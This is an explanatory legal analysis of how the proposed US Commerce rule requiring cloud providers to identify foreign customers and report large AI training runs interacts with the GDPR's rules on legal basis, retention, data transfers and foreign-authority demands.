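# Do US cloud know-your-customer rules for AI compute conflict with the GDPR?

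## What the proposed rule demands and where it meets the GDPR

In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers, keep the records for at least two years, and notify the government when a foreign customer trains certain large AI models. Banks have long run similar checks, known as "know your customer" (KYC). The proposal covers infrastructure as a service (IaaS), meaning rented computing, storage or networking on which the customer runs software it chooses. This includes both a cluster of AI chips rented by the month and a single small virtual server on a free trial.

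Many of the foreign customers are in the European Union, where the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits what a company may do with information about living people. Trade associations whose members sell in Europe warned that the US rule could conflict with the GDPR. An American company that rents out AI compute in Frankfurt or Dublin could face civil or criminal penalties for breaking the US rule and a fine of up to 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover for breaking the GDPR. If obeying one law meant breaking the other, the company would have to risk one of the penalties or stop selling to Europeans.

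### Two executive orders and one proposal

The rule stems from *Executive Order 13984*, which President Trump signed on 19 January 2021. The order describes how foreign hackers rent American servers, attack from them, and move to new ones before investigators can obtain information through legal process. Foreign resellers make this easier. The order gave Commerce 180 days to propose regulations and listed the records that providers should keep on each foreign customer, including a national identification number.

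Commerce took three years to propose the rule. It asked for comments in September 2021 and received 21. One of its questions concerned the GDPR and California's privacy statute. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of Commerce in charge of the rule, records differing replies in the proposal itself, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). Many commenters wanted American investigators to regain access to domain-name registration data, which had become harder to get once the GDPR applied. Others wanted the handling of customers' data to stay consistent with the GDPR, and some asked Commerce not to upset ongoing negotiations on international data flows. Commerce replied briefly that it had sought consistency with international obligations.

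In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a broad order on AI. Under it, the unfinished rule would also require providers to report foreign customers who train large AI models and to make their foreign resellers verify customers too. The proposal published on 29 January 2024 covered both orders. Comments closed on 29 April 2024.

### Which companies the rule would cover

A "US IaaS provider" is any US person that offers IaaS, including American resellers of someone else's capacity. Foreign branches of American companies count as US persons. The Bureau of Industry and Security clarified that foreign subsidiaries are not US IaaS providers, after commenters argued that including them would exceed Order 13984.

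That exclusion matters a great deal in Europe, but it may be narrower than it looks. Suppose an Irish subsidiary has an account with its American parent and resells the parent's capacity to European customers. It would seem to be a foreign reseller, defined as any non-US person with an account for reselling IaaS to third parties. The subsidiary would then avoid the direct duties but still have to do most of the same work, because its parent would have to require it. Commerce did not discuss this case.

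The proposed rule also covers a broad range of services. Its definition includes content delivery networks, proxy services and domain-name resolution, but not domain-name registration. Most of the people whose data a provider would collect are not involved in training AI models.

### The identity file

Each provider would need a customer identification program (CIP): written procedures for collecting, verifying and storing customers' identity data. Providers could design their own according to their size and risks, above a fixed minimum. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, the provider would have to obtain:

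- the customer's full legal name or, for a company, every name under which it does business;
- a street address or principal place of business, and the locations from which the customer will use the service;
- the means and source of payment, such as a card number, account number or cryptocurrency wallet address;
- an email address;
- telephone contact details;
- the IP addresses (the numbers that identify a connection to the internet) used to reach or administer the account, with the date and time of each access.

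The last item, a record of every login, differs from the rest because it grows for as long as the account is open, whereas a customer enters a name and address only once. The preamble mentions only the IP addresses, but the regulatory text also lists the timestamps, as Order 13984 did before it.

The preamble and the regulatory text also differ on whose data the provider must collect. The preamble applies the minimum list to all prospective customers. The regulatory text applies it to foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners, but the provider must still learn enough about everyone else to tell who is a US person. US persons therefore provide some data under either version, though the provider need not verify accounts that belong wholly to them.

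A beneficial owner is an individual who substantially controls a customer or owns at least 25 percent of it. The Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that providers collect the same information on these people as on customers. Read literally, the proposal would require an investor with 30 percent of a Dutch start-up to give the start-up's cloud provider an address, email and telephone number, even if the investor had never used the account.

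Commerce left national identification numbers off the list, although Order 13984 named them, because it considered collecting them unduly burdensome and unnecessary for verifying identity. Providers could still end up storing the numbers, because those that check passports or identity cards must keep "a copy or description" of the document they relied on, though a description can omit the number.

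A provider may verify a customer's identity with documents, other methods or both, as long as it can form a reasonable belief that it knows who the customer is. If it cannot, its procedures must specify when to refuse the account, when to allow restricted or monitored use while verification continues, and when to close the account. The procedures must also offer redress to legitimate customers who fail the check.

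The provider would then have to keep the file for at least two years after the customer closes the account or last uses it, and the proposal sets no maximum. Commerce reasoned that investigators might need the file if an account later came under suspicion. Within the company, only employees with a need to know could see the file, and the provider would have to protect it by encryption or similar means. The definition of a CIP also includes notifying customers about the disclosure of their data, but the operative section does not specify what the notice must contain.

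### What reaches Commerce

The identity file would mostly stay with the provider. Each year the provider would send Commerce a certification describing its procedures, its number of customers, its foreign resellers and the accounts it could not verify. Commerce could also ask for the written CIP and get it within ten days. The stated purpose of the records is to "facilitate law enforcement requests", so a European customer's name would usually reach the US government through a later request in a particular investigation.

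An American provider could deal only with foreign resellers that run a CIP of the same standard, and it would have to submit annual certifications for them. If a reseller failed to fix known problems, the provider would have to end the relationship within 30 days. A German reseller would therefore collect identity data on its own German customers because of a US regulation, but the ordinary certifications would not require the reseller to send each customer's file to the United States.

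The proposed rule would require a provider to file an AI training report within 15 days of a transaction that could allow a foreign person to train a covered model, or within 15 days of learning about it. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that such a transaction has occurred, so a provider could not avoid reporting by ignoring signs of one. A foreign reseller would report to its American provider within 15 days, and the provider would pass the report on within 30 days of the transaction. The Bureau of Industry and Security left the technical threshold for covered models to later interpretive rules.

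The report repeats the identity file, including payment details, IP addresses and the names of beneficial owners. It also describes the training run, giving the estimated number of computing operations, the start and end dates, the type of AI chip, the security around the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), and any serious breach in the past four years. The report does not have to include the training data or other content that the customer stores on the servers, but Commerce could follow up with requests for more information if it saw a national security concern.

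The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the statute behind most US sanctions, sets the penalties. The maximum civil penalty is $250,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A wilful violation is a crime, with a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison.

### Where the proposal stands in December 2026

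No provider has to do any of this today. On 20 January 2025, President Trump used Order 14148 to revoke Order 14110. Order 13984 appears to remain in force. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026), published in March, extends the underlying emergency for another year and lists both orders among the steps taken under it, but marks only Order 14110 as revoked.

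Customer identification rests on Order 13984, so it keeps its legal basis despite the revocation of Order 14110. Commerce derived the training reports from Order 14110, and Order 13984 contains nothing about AI, so Commerce would need other authority to make the reports binding. The explicit mandate for reseller verification also came from Order 14110, but Order 13984 does mention verifying a "sub-lessee", and Commerce could try to rely on that.

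The proposed rule (docket DOC-2021-0007, RIN 0694-AJ35) is probably dormant, as Commerce appears to have neither finished nor formally dropped it. It was still on the Bureau of Industry and Security's agenda at the end of 2024, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews New Emerging Tech Controls, AI Chip Rule* (2024). The policy database entry AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy from March 2025, lists it as proposed and not finalised. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket* summarises Commerce's 2026 agenda and does not list the rule among the pending, completed or withdrawn items. This absence is weak evidence because the summary covers only rules affecting trade, though it does include several similar technology-security rules. The bureau's November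 2026 rule on remote access to advanced chips, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), has its own number (0694-AK50) and does not finalise the older proposal.

### The GDPR in outline

The GDPR protects personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. It does not cover data about a company itself, such as its name, legal form and registered office. This excludes much of the identity file when the customer is a corporation, as it nearly always will be for a large training run. The GDPR still covers data about beneficial owners, named contacts, and administrators whose logins the provider records. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2016 that even a changing IP address can be personal data for a website operator with legal means of finding out who was using it. A cloud provider that keeps the person's name in the same file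 can identify them more easily. For an individual customer, practically every item on the list is personal data.

The controller is the party that decides why and how to process personal data, and it is responsible for that processing. A cloud provider is usually only a processor for the data its customers store on its servers, because it acts on their instructions. But it is the controller for its own account records. The proposed rule concerns those records, so the provider cannot pass the responsibility to its customer.

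The GDPR requires a legal basis for any processing of personal data, including collecting and keeping it. Article 6 lists six: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, and legitimate interests that the person's own rights do not outweigh. The regulation also restricts any transfer of personal data to a country outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). It does not define "transfer", but European regulators take it to mean that an organisation subject to the GDPR makes data available to another organisation in such a country.

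Under Article 3, the GDPR covers processing in the context of the activities of an establishment in the EU, wherever the computers are. It also covers companies without an establishment there if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour. The GDPR therefore clearly applies to an Irish subsidiary, a German reseller, and an American provider that markets trial accounts to developers in Berlin. Whether the GDPR applies to a provider with no European presence that sells only to European companies is less clear, because Article 3 refers to offering services to individuals.

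The proposed rule and the GDPR also differ in whom they cover. The rule distinguishes customers by whether they are US persons, a category that includes US citizens and people located in the United States. The GDPR has no nationality test. A provider need not verify an American citizen living in Munich, who is a US person, but the GDPR protects the data the provider collects to establish that status. The GDPR also covers a Brazilian customer of a Dublin establishment, even if the customer has never been to Europe.

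These provisions date from 2016. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments, including a narrower definition of personal data that would depend on whether the company holding the data can identify the person. The proposal is not binding until the European Parliament and the Council adopt it, and the new definition would make little difference to a provider that has to identify its customers.

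Set side by side, the American duties and the European provisions meet at these points:

| Duty in the proposed rule | Personal data involved | GDPR provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting identity data | Contact and payment details, beneficial owners, login records | Legal basis (Article 6); collecting no more than necessary (Article 5) |
| Verifying identity | Identity documents or other checks | The same, plus national rules on identification numbers (Article 87) |
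| Keeping records for two years or more | The whole file | Keeping data no longer than necessary (Article 5) |
| Making resellers do the same | The reseller's customer file in Europe | Articles 5 and 6; transfer rules if the file leaves Europe |
| Reporting AI training | Identity data on the customer and its owners | Transfer rules (Articles 44 to 49), including Article 48 on demands by foreign authorities |

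### Three claims about "conflict"

Critics of the proposal tend to conflate three different complaints. For example, a trade association could be right that EU officials would resent the rule but wrong that a provider in Dublin would break the law by following it.

The US rule and the GDPR conflict directly only if the US rule requires a specific act that the GDPR forbids, for the same company and the same data, and the company has no lawful way to comply with both. Tension at one of the points in the table is not enough to show this, because the GDPR often permits an act on one legal basis that it would not permit on another.

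It is easier to show that complying with both laws would be expensive than that the laws conflict. A company might satisfy both by writing new privacy notices, separating European records from American ones and paying lawyers to document each decision. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that its proposal would cost between about $271,000 and $171 million a year in total, depending mainly on whether it covers 25 companies or 1,837. None of the seven cost items is for foreign privacy law, and the estimate leaves out what foreign resellers would spend on their own programs. The bureau also assumed at most 1,000 new covered accounts per provider each year, which looks very low given that it describes the market in the same document as dominated by four large companies.

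The proposed rule could do political damage even if every provider handled its identity files lawfully. Much of the personal data that flows from the EU to American companies is transferred under the Data Privacy Framework (DPF), a 2023 arrangement for US companies that have joined it. The DPF depends on an adequacy decision, the European Commission's finding that the data will be well enough protected on arrival. The EU's Court of Justice struck down the DPF's two predecessors, in 2015 and 2020, largely over the US government's access to Europeans' data. A rule under which American companies keep identity files on foreigners so that investigators can request them could give the framework's opponents another argument.

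## Whether providers may collect, verify and keep the identity data

Commerce addressed the GDPR in a single sentence of the proposal. Replying to the 2021 commenters, its Bureau of Industry and Security gave two possible reasons why the rule would respect other countries' laws. Either those laws do not protect the data that providers would collect, or the collection "falls into relevant exemptions". The bureau cited no article of the GDPR, whose text gives little support to either reason.

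The first reason applies only to data about companies, and much of the identity data is about people. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from ITIF, a Washington technology policy think tank, pointed out that foreign privacy laws may cover email and IP addresses as well as names and street addresses.

It is unclear which exemptions Commerce had in mind. The GDPR does not apply to police and prosecutors investigating crimes, who are covered by a separate directive, but that exclusion does not extend to a cloud company that keeps records for them. Article 23 lets governments restrict data protection rights for national security or criminal investigations, but only through EU or member state legislation, so a US regulation cannot do it. Commerce may have meant the legal bases in Article 6, but these are requirements rather than exemptions, since every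 company needs one to process personal data. Whether the US rules are compatible with the GDPR depends largely on whether one of them applies.

### Why a US legal duty is not enough

An American regulation cannot give providers a legal basis under Article 6(1)(c), which permits processing that a company needs to carry out to meet a legal obligation. Article 6(3), as GDPR.eu's *General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR)* reproduces it, requires that obligation to come from "Union law" or "Member State law to which the controller is subject". If foreign law counted, any government could authorise the processing of Europeans' data by ordering it.

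The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, takes the same view. Its *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 GDPR* (2025) reaffirm that a foreign authority's request is not in itself a legal basis, though an international agreement can turn such a request into a binding obligation. The EU and the United States have no such agreement on identifying cloud customers. The guidelines concern requests to disclose data, so they apply to collection only by analogy, but Article 6(3) covers both disclosure and collection.

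The collection may still be legal, but the provider has to justify it on another basis, and most of the alternatives are weak. A public task must also rest on EU or national law. Consent must be freely given, and it isn't if the provider has to turn away anyone who withholds the data. People can also withdraw consent at any time, while the provider would have to keep the file for two years after the account closes.

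A provider's contract with the customer is a legal basis for processing some of the identity data. A developer who rents a server in their own name has to give a name, an email address and a means of payment. But the EU's Court of Justice interpreted this basis narrowly in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt*, a 2023 case about Facebook's use of personal data. According to SCL's *CJEU rules that a national competition authority can find*, the processing must be "objectively indispensable" to the main subject matter of the contract. A provider can supply a server without checking the customer's passport. Commenters told the Bureau of Industry and Security that providers normally require an email address and a payment method but otherwise collect no uniform set of data, which suggests that the rest is dispensable. The contract basis also covers only parties to the contract, so when the customer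 is a company, it doesn't cover the company's administrators and shareholders.

### Legitimate interests

Most of the file would therefore have to rest on Article 6(1)(f). Under that provision, the company or a third party must have a legitimate interest, the processing must be necessary for that interest, and the interests and rights of the person concerned must not override it.

A cloud provider can easily name a legitimate interest. In a 2024 case about a Dutch tennis association, the Court of Justice confirmed that even a purely commercial interest can qualify (Li, 2024, *Latest Updates on The Legitimate Interest Ground for Processing Personal Data*). The GDPR's recitals mention preventing fraud and securing networks as legitimate interests. Providers lose money to stolen cards, and their other customers suffer when criminals get a block of IP addresses blacklisted.

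But Commerce wants the records for a different purpose, to help American investigators. In the *Meta* case the Court held that a private company cannot, in principle, claim sharing information with law enforcement as its own legitimate interest, because that aim is unrelated to its business. Clifford Chance's *European Court of Justice in Facebook Ruling Clarifies Interplay* (2023) described the ruling as challenging a basis companies had relied on for such disclosures. The EDPB has since applied the point to storage. According to 2B Advice's *Article 48 GDPR* (2025), its final guidelines rule out legitimate interests as a basis for storing data in case investigators want them later. Commerce gave almost exactly that reason for the two-year retention period.

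A provider would therefore have to justify the identity data it collects and keeps by its own security needs, and could not do so just by relabelling the purpose. For example, if its fraud team has no use for a shareholder's telephone number, fraud prevention does not justify collecting it.

A provider might argue instead that it has a legitimate interest in avoiding American penalties. The EDPB's consultation draft on legitimate interests, *Guidelines 1/2024* (2024), weighs against this argument. It states, in a passage quoted in JD Supra's *GDPR*, that people's rights and interests would usually "override" a company's interest in obeying a foreign law enforcement request to avoid sanctions. This reasoning applies fairly well to customer identification rules, although the draft leaves some room for exceptions and a standing duty to identify customers is less intrusive than a demand for one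 person's records.

### Do identity checks reduce abuse?

Processing is necessary only if the provider could not achieve the same aim about as well by less intrusive means. If identity checks do not keep abusers out, the provider can hardly call them necessary for security.

In December 2022 the White House asked the President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC), a body of industry executives, to study how foreign attackers abuse American infrastructure. *Addressing the Abuse of Domestic Infrastructure by Foreign Malicious Actors*, the committee's report, is the best-known assessment of the checks described in Order 13984. It concluded that they "would be unlikely to decrease" the abuse. The experts who briefed the committee expected state-backed hackers to pass as Americans by using compromised US internet connections and phone numbers. They also expected the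 market in stolen identities to grow, and thought some attackers would move to foreign hosts that do not cooperate with investigators.

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade association of hosting companies and domain registrars, quoted the same finding from the September 2023 final report. The coalition told Commerce that the record contained "zero substantial evidence" that the rule would improve security.

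There are several objections to the finding. NSTAC was judging a version of the rule that included national identification numbers, which Commerce later dropped, but the evasion methods the briefers described would work at least as well against a rule without them. A better objection is that the evidence was thin. NSTAC acknowledged that nobody had briefed it on rigorous studies of the policy options for telling foreign abusers from domestic ones. Its briefers also disagreed about identity checks, and some government officials expected the checks to improve threat monitoring. The finding is therefore a judgement by informed people, some of whose companies would have had to pay for the checks. The briefers also complained that the order did not clearly cover customers of foreign resellers, but the 2024 proposal covers them.

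A security measure can be useful without stopping the most capable attackers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Trust & Safety in Cloud Services* describes attackers who move quickly from one account to the next, and an identity check would slow them down at every sign-up. But the paper also describes a busy criminal trade in stolen credentials for existing accounts, many of them dormant, and a check at sign-up doesn't stop criminals from using those accounts.

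Nobody has shown whether the checks work. Under the GDPR this uncertainty counts against the provider, because Article 5(2) requires the controller to demonstrate that it complies. A provider with good fraud statistics of its own might manage this for risky accounts, such as free trials opened with prepaid cards, but doing so for every foreign customer would be much harder.

Even if a provider shows that it needs the identity data, it still has to weigh its interest against those of the people the data describes. Encryption and restricted staff access count in its favour, and so does the ordinary nature of most of the data. Much depends on what people could reasonably expect. A customer who opens an account expects the provider to know who they are, but a passive investor in the customer's company probably does not. People can also have particular reasons to worry. One NSTAC briefer warned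 that foreigners living under authoritarian governments might avoid American services for fear that their own security agencies would obtain the data.

### How much data, and for how long

Even when a provider has a legal basis, Article 5 allows it to process only the data necessary for its purpose (data minimisation) and to keep them no longer than that purpose requires (storage limitation).

Several critics argued that the rule would force providers to check everyone. ITIF reasoned that a foreign customer could otherwise avoid the checks by claiming to be American. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition added that the threat of fines would lead cautious companies to fully verify customers even for low-risk services. The regulatory text partly supports these critics because it requires "reasonable due diligence" on anyone who claims to be a US person.

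This is a serious objection to the rule, but it has less to do with the GDPR than it first appears. Most of the additional people are Americans in America, whom the GDPR protects only if the provider handles their data through a European establishment. A reseller in Germany has few American customers, so it would have to verify nearly everyone anyway. The difficult cases are people like the American in Munich, who may have to show a passport to prove that the rule does not require the provider to verify them. The Bureau of Industry and Security seems to have seen the problem, because it asked whether providers should have to securely delete data on accounts that turn out to be wholly American, but it did not include that requirement in the proposed text.

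Keeping the data is harder to defend. BSA (2024), a trade association for software companies such as Microsoft and Oracle, asked Commerce to replace the two-year minimum retention period with a 90-day maximum. It argued that stored identity data attract thieves and that two years could cause tension with allies who value data minimisation. It also cited guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is part of Commerce, that advises organisations to keep information only as long as necessary. BSA did not explain why the limit should be 90 days.

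The GDPR sets no fixed retention period, so keeping the data for two years is not unlawful in itself. Providers will have to keep some of the data for longer whatever Commerce does. German tax law, for instance, makes companies keep invoices for eight years, and because this is a national law, it satisfies Article 6(3). But it justifies keeping invoices for tax purposes, not passport descriptions or shareholders' contact details.

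The login records are the part of the file most open to challenge under the GDPR. The two-year retention period starts when the account is closed or last used, so if a customer stayed until 2035, the provider would have to keep a 2027 login record until 2037. The French data protection regulator recommended in 2021 that companies generally keep security logs for six months to a year, or longer where they can justify it. BSA's 90-day period would barely shorten the retention of old logins if it started on the same date.

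People's right to object makes the problem worse. Under Article 21, anyone whose data a company processes on the basis of legitimate interests may object, and the company must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds to continue. If it cannot, Article 17 requires it to erase the data. Article 17 exempts data that a company must keep by law, but only if the law is that of the EU or a member state. A provider that received a valid objection would therefore have to delete records that the American rule ordered it to keep. This direct conflict would arise only for people who object, and only where the provider has no compelling grounds of its own to keep the data.

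### Identity checks that EU law requires

EU law itself obliges some companies to find out who their customers are.

| Law | Who identifies whom | How long they keep the data |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-money-laundering rules | Banks and other listed businesses identify customers and their beneficial owners | Five years after the relationship ends |
| Digital Services Act, Article 30 | Online marketplaces identify the traders who sell on them to consumers | Six months after the contract ends |
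| NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity, Article 28 | Domain registries and registrars identify domain holders | No period fixed in the directive |
| Proposed US rule | IaaS providers and foreign resellers identify foreign customers and their beneficial owners | At least two years after the account closes or was last used |

The data are much the same as those Commerce's rule covers. Marketplaces collect a trader's name, address, telephone number, email, payment account details and a copy of an identity document or an electronic equivalent. Banks look for individuals who own about a quarter or more of a company, the threshold Commerce chose. The EU also adopted the domain-name duty partly to fight abuse of the internet's infrastructure, so a European regulator would struggle to argue that identifying customers has no security value. Briefers told NSTAC in 2023 that no comparable regime for internet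 companies existed outside the United States, but they seem to have overlooked NIS2, which the EU adopted in 2022.

These laws show that the EU accepts identity checks, and even long retention, when its own legislature has decided that they are worth the intrusion. They do not give a cloud provider a legal basis for checks that the legislature has not ordered. NIS2 regulates cloud providers but does not require them to identify their customers. During the 2021 consultation, ITIF's *Comments to the U.S. Commerce Department on Deterring Malicious Cyber-Enabled Threats* noted that the Digital Services Act, then a draft, might require online intermediaries to identify their business customers. The final text limits that duty to marketplaces, a choice that a European critic of the American rule could reasonably cite.

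The Court of Justice's November 2022 ruling on registers of beneficial owners, which critics of the rule might also cite, does not prohibit what Commerce proposes. The Court struck down an EU provision that opened the registers to the general public, because it interfered seriously with the owners' privacy and went further than strictly necessary. The Court left in place the collection of the data and their use by authorities and banks, and Commerce's proposal would keep the identity data from the public. The ruling does confirm that the identity of a company's owners deserves strong protection, and the registers held less than Commerce wants. They gave the public an owner's name, month and year of birth, nationality, country of residence and share in the company, but no email address, telephone number or home address.

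### A German reseller and a French start-up

Suppose a German company resells capacity from an American cloud provider, and a French AI start-up wants to rent some. One person owns 30 percent of the start-up and has never used its servers.

The German company is a foreign reseller, so its American supplier must make it run a CIP. The reseller's duty comes from the supply contract and Commerce does not regulate it directly, so it has an even weaker claim to a "legal obligation" than the American provider does. It is still the controller of the file and answers for it to a German regulator. The supplier may share that responsibility. In a 2024 case about IAB Europe, an advertising trade body, the Court of Justice held that an organisation that sets binding rules for other companies' processing can be a joint controller of data it never sees.

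Most of the sign-up data poses no problem under the GDPR. The start-up's name and registered office are not personal data. The reseller needs a contact person and an administrator's email address to do business, and it can justify keeping login records for a reasonable period as a security measure.

Collecting the shareholder's data is the hardest to justify, because the shareholder has no contract with the reseller and could not consent freely if refusing meant that their company lost its computing. The reseller would have to rely on its commercial interest in keeping its supplier, which could cut it off for running a defective customer identification program. That interest is real and lawful, but it is uncertain whether it outweighs the shareholder's interests. Accepting it would let a foreign government use a supply contract to bring about data collection that Article 6(3) prevents it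 from ordering directly.

The reseller can improve its position by collecting as little data as possible. French companies already declare owners of more than 25 percent to a national register, so the start-up could give the reseller the shareholder's name and the size of the holding from its own entry. Under the proposed rule, the reseller could record a business address instead of a home address, and a description of an identity document instead of a copy. The second option would matter if the shareholder were German, because German law restricts copying identity cards and passing on the copies. Article 14 of the GDPR would also require the reseller to tell the shareholder, normally within a month, what data it holds, why it holds it, and that they may object.

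With these precautions, the reseller could probably defend holding the shareholder's name and stake while the start-up remains a customer. Keeping the shareholder's contact details for two years after the start-up leaves would be much harder to justify. If the shareholder objected and the reseller had no reason of its own to keep the data, the reseller would have to choose between complying with the GDPR and meeting its supplier's requirements.

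### When the reseller is the provider's own subsidiary

Large American providers often sell in Europe through subsidiaries. Commerce excluded these subsidiaries from the definition of a US IaaS provider, but those that resell the parent's capacity probably count as foreign resellers. That depends on whether they hold an "account", which the proposed rule defines as any formal business relationship for providing IaaS in which the parties record the transactions. An agreement under which a parent supplies capacity to its Irish subsidiary fits that definition.

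Nothing in the definition exempts affiliated companies, and a parent facing penalties would be unwise to assume that they are exempt. This reading can still be disputed. The commenters who asked for the exclusion wanted products offered by foreign subsidiaries kept out of the rule, and Commerce appeared to agree. The reseller provisions also fit a corporate group badly, because an American parent would have to certify its subsidiary's program every year and stop dealing with the subsidiary within 30 days if it knew that the subsidiary had not fixed its failings.

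Much would depend on how the group organises its sales. A subsidiary that sells its own service on servers it owns might fall outside the rule, because the product would belong to an Irish company and run outside the United States. If customers contract with the American parent and the subsidiary only handles marketing, the parent must identify them itself, and the GDPR will usually still apply because the sales are linked to an establishment in the EU. A subsidiary that resells the parent's capacity would be in the same position as the German reseller.

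## Whether the data may go to the United States and its government

A provider that may lawfully hold a customer's identity data still needs a further justification for sending them to the United States. Articles 44 to 50 of the GDPR govern these transfers. The EDPB describes a "two-step test", under which the sender needs a legal basis under Article 6 and then a ground for the transfer itself. A German reseller with no legal basis for disclosing a shareholder's telephone number therefore cannot send it to the United States, even to a recipient that has joined the DPF.

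### What counts as a transfer

Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 05/2021 on the Interplay between the application of Article 3* (2023), a transfer requires a sender covered by the GDPR and a separate recipient outside the European Economic Area. Wiggin's *European Data Protection Board consults on guidelines* explains that the recipient counts whether or not the GDPR also covers it.

People who type their own details into an American provider's website are not making a transfer. JD Supra compares this to buying something from an online shop. But most customers that train large AI models are companies. When a French start-up tells an American provider who its administrators and shareholders are, it is transferring other people's data abroad and is responsible for that transfer.

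The simplest ground for a transfer is the DPF, which had more than 3,700 participants in November 2026 (Duball, 2026, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*). A provider that has not joined can sign standard contractual clauses, a model contract from the European Commission in which the recipient promises European-style protection. The sender must then assess whether American law would prevent the recipient from keeping that promise. If neither ground fits, the sender may be able to rely on Article 49's exceptions for specific situations, which the EDPB interprets narrowly and mainly reserves for occasional transfers.

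| Movement of data | Is it a transfer? | What could permit it |
|---|---|---|
| An individual gives their own details to an American provider | No | No transfer ground needed |
| A European company gives an American provider data on its staff and owners | Yes, by the customer | DPF or standard clauses |
| A European reseller or subsidiary passes customer data to its American supplier or parent | Yes | DPF or standard clauses |
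| An American provider gives data to Commerce or investigators | Yes, on the EDPB's criteria, if the GDPR covers the provider's own processing | In practice, only an Article 49 exception |

### AI training reports

If the French start-up from the earlier example began a training run large enough to be covered by the proposed rule, its German reseller would have to send the American provider a report with identity data on the start-up's 30 percent shareholder. The provider would then pass the report to the Commerce Department.

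The DPF or standard clauses could cover the reseller's transfer to the provider, but the reseller would still need a legal basis for it. The EDPB rules out contract as a legal basis for answering a foreign authority's request and accepts legitimate interests only in "exceptional circumstances". Those statements concern requests sent directly to a European company, but it is hard to justify treating a report differently when the reseller compiles it only so that its supplier can give it to an authority.

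If the GDPR does not cover the provider's own processing, what the provider may do with the report depends on the terms on which it received the data. A DPF participant may depart from the framework's principles as far as necessary to meet national security or law enforcement requirements, including when a government regulation creates a conflicting obligation. Standard clauses are stricter and would require the provider to tell the reseller about a binding demand where the law allowed, check whether the demand was lawful, and challenge it if there were reasonable grounds to think it was not.

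The provider's position is worse if the start-up rents directly from it and the GDPR covers the sale, for example because the provider has a sales office in Dublin. Under the EDPB's criteria, the report to Commerce is then itself a transfer, even if the data have always been in Virginia. The provider could argue that the GDPR's transfer rules were never meant to cover data passing between two American parties inside the United States. A court could accept this, because the EDPB's guidelines do not bind the courts. If the argument fails, the provider has few options. Commerce cannot join the DPF, which is for companies, and it is unlikely to sign European contract clauses with every provider.

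The remaining option is Article 49, which has an exception for "important reasons of public interest". Under Article 49(4), the interest must be recognised in EU law or the law of the member state to which the controller is subject, so it is not enough that Commerce wants the reports for US national security. The EU recognises an interest in fighting cybercrime, but it is much less clear that it recognises one in telling the US government who is training large models. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to notify the European Commission, so EU law does treat such information as important to the public, but it sends the information to a European regulator.

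The other exceptions are not much better. The exception for legal claims requires a link to particular proceedings, which a routine report lacks. Explicit consent must be freely given here too. A last-resort exception for "compelling legitimate interests" covers only non-repetitive transfers about a limited number of people, and the company must inform its regulator each time. A small provider with one reportable customer might qualify for it, but a large provider that files reports under a standing duty probably would not.

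For a provider that sells directly into the EU, the reports to Commerce therefore come close to conflicting directly with the GDPR. The problem is limited to the personal data in them, such as the shareholder's contact details and the administrators' login records. Commerce could learn which company was training a model and how much computing it used without receiving any of that data.

### Demands from foreign authorities

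Article 48 of the GDPR provides that a foreign court's judgment or an authority's decision requiring disclosure of personal data "may only be recognised or enforceable" if it rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. The EDPB interprets this to mean that foreign orders have no automatic effect in Europe. Without such an agreement, a European company may still answer a request if it has a legal basis and a separate ground for the transfer, both of which must come from outside Article 48.

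The proposed rule would mostly fall outside Article 48. The EDPB guidelines cover only demands addressed to companies in the EU, and they exclude cases where an authority asks an American parent for data and the parent asks its European subsidiary. The subsidiary's disclosure to its parent is still a transfer, for which an adequacy decision may be "a relevant tool". The same reasoning probably applies to independent resellers, because Commerce would regulate the American provider, which would bind the reseller by contract. If the provider failed to report, Commerce could penalise it in the United States without asking a European court to enforce anything.

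A European regulator might object that this lets Commerce do indirectly what Article 48 was written to prevent. The GDPR's recitals, which warn about foreign laws that reach into the EU, support that concern. But under the EDPB's reading, whether Article 48 applies depends on who receives the demand, so it would apply only if an American agency wrote to the German reseller itself. The reseller should then generally refer the agency to the German authorities, who handle such requests under the legal assistance treaties with the United States.

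### Identity files that stay with the provider

The ordinary CIP records raise fewer transfer problems because the provider or reseller would keep them until an investigator demanded them. A German reseller can store its file in Frankfurt without transferring it.

Storing data in Europe gives less protection when an American company controls them. The CLOUD Act, a US statute from 2018, lets investigators with the proper legal process obtain data from an American provider even if the provider stores them abroad. Voci (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, noted that European officials regularly criticise the Act. If an American parent controls its Irish subsidiary's customer files, investigators can demand them from the parent. An American supplier does not normally control an independent German reseller's files, so investigators would need European help to get them. A newer protocol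 to the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime would also allow some direct requests to companies, but only between countries that have ratified it.

The CLOUD Act already applies to the account records that American providers keep. The proposed rule would increase the amount of data investigators could demand, but it would not create their power to demand it. A provider has a somewhat better case under Article 49 when it answers a demand about one account than when it files routine reports, because the demand belongs to a particular investigation and the disclosure is not systematic.

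### Would the reports break American law?

Several commenters argued that the AI training reports would also be illegal under US law. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 bars companies that offer computer storage or processing to the public from giving customer records to the government, unless the government uses the right legal process or an exception applies. According to the civil liberties group CDT (2024), the Act covers most IaaS providers and protects much of the information that the reports would contain.

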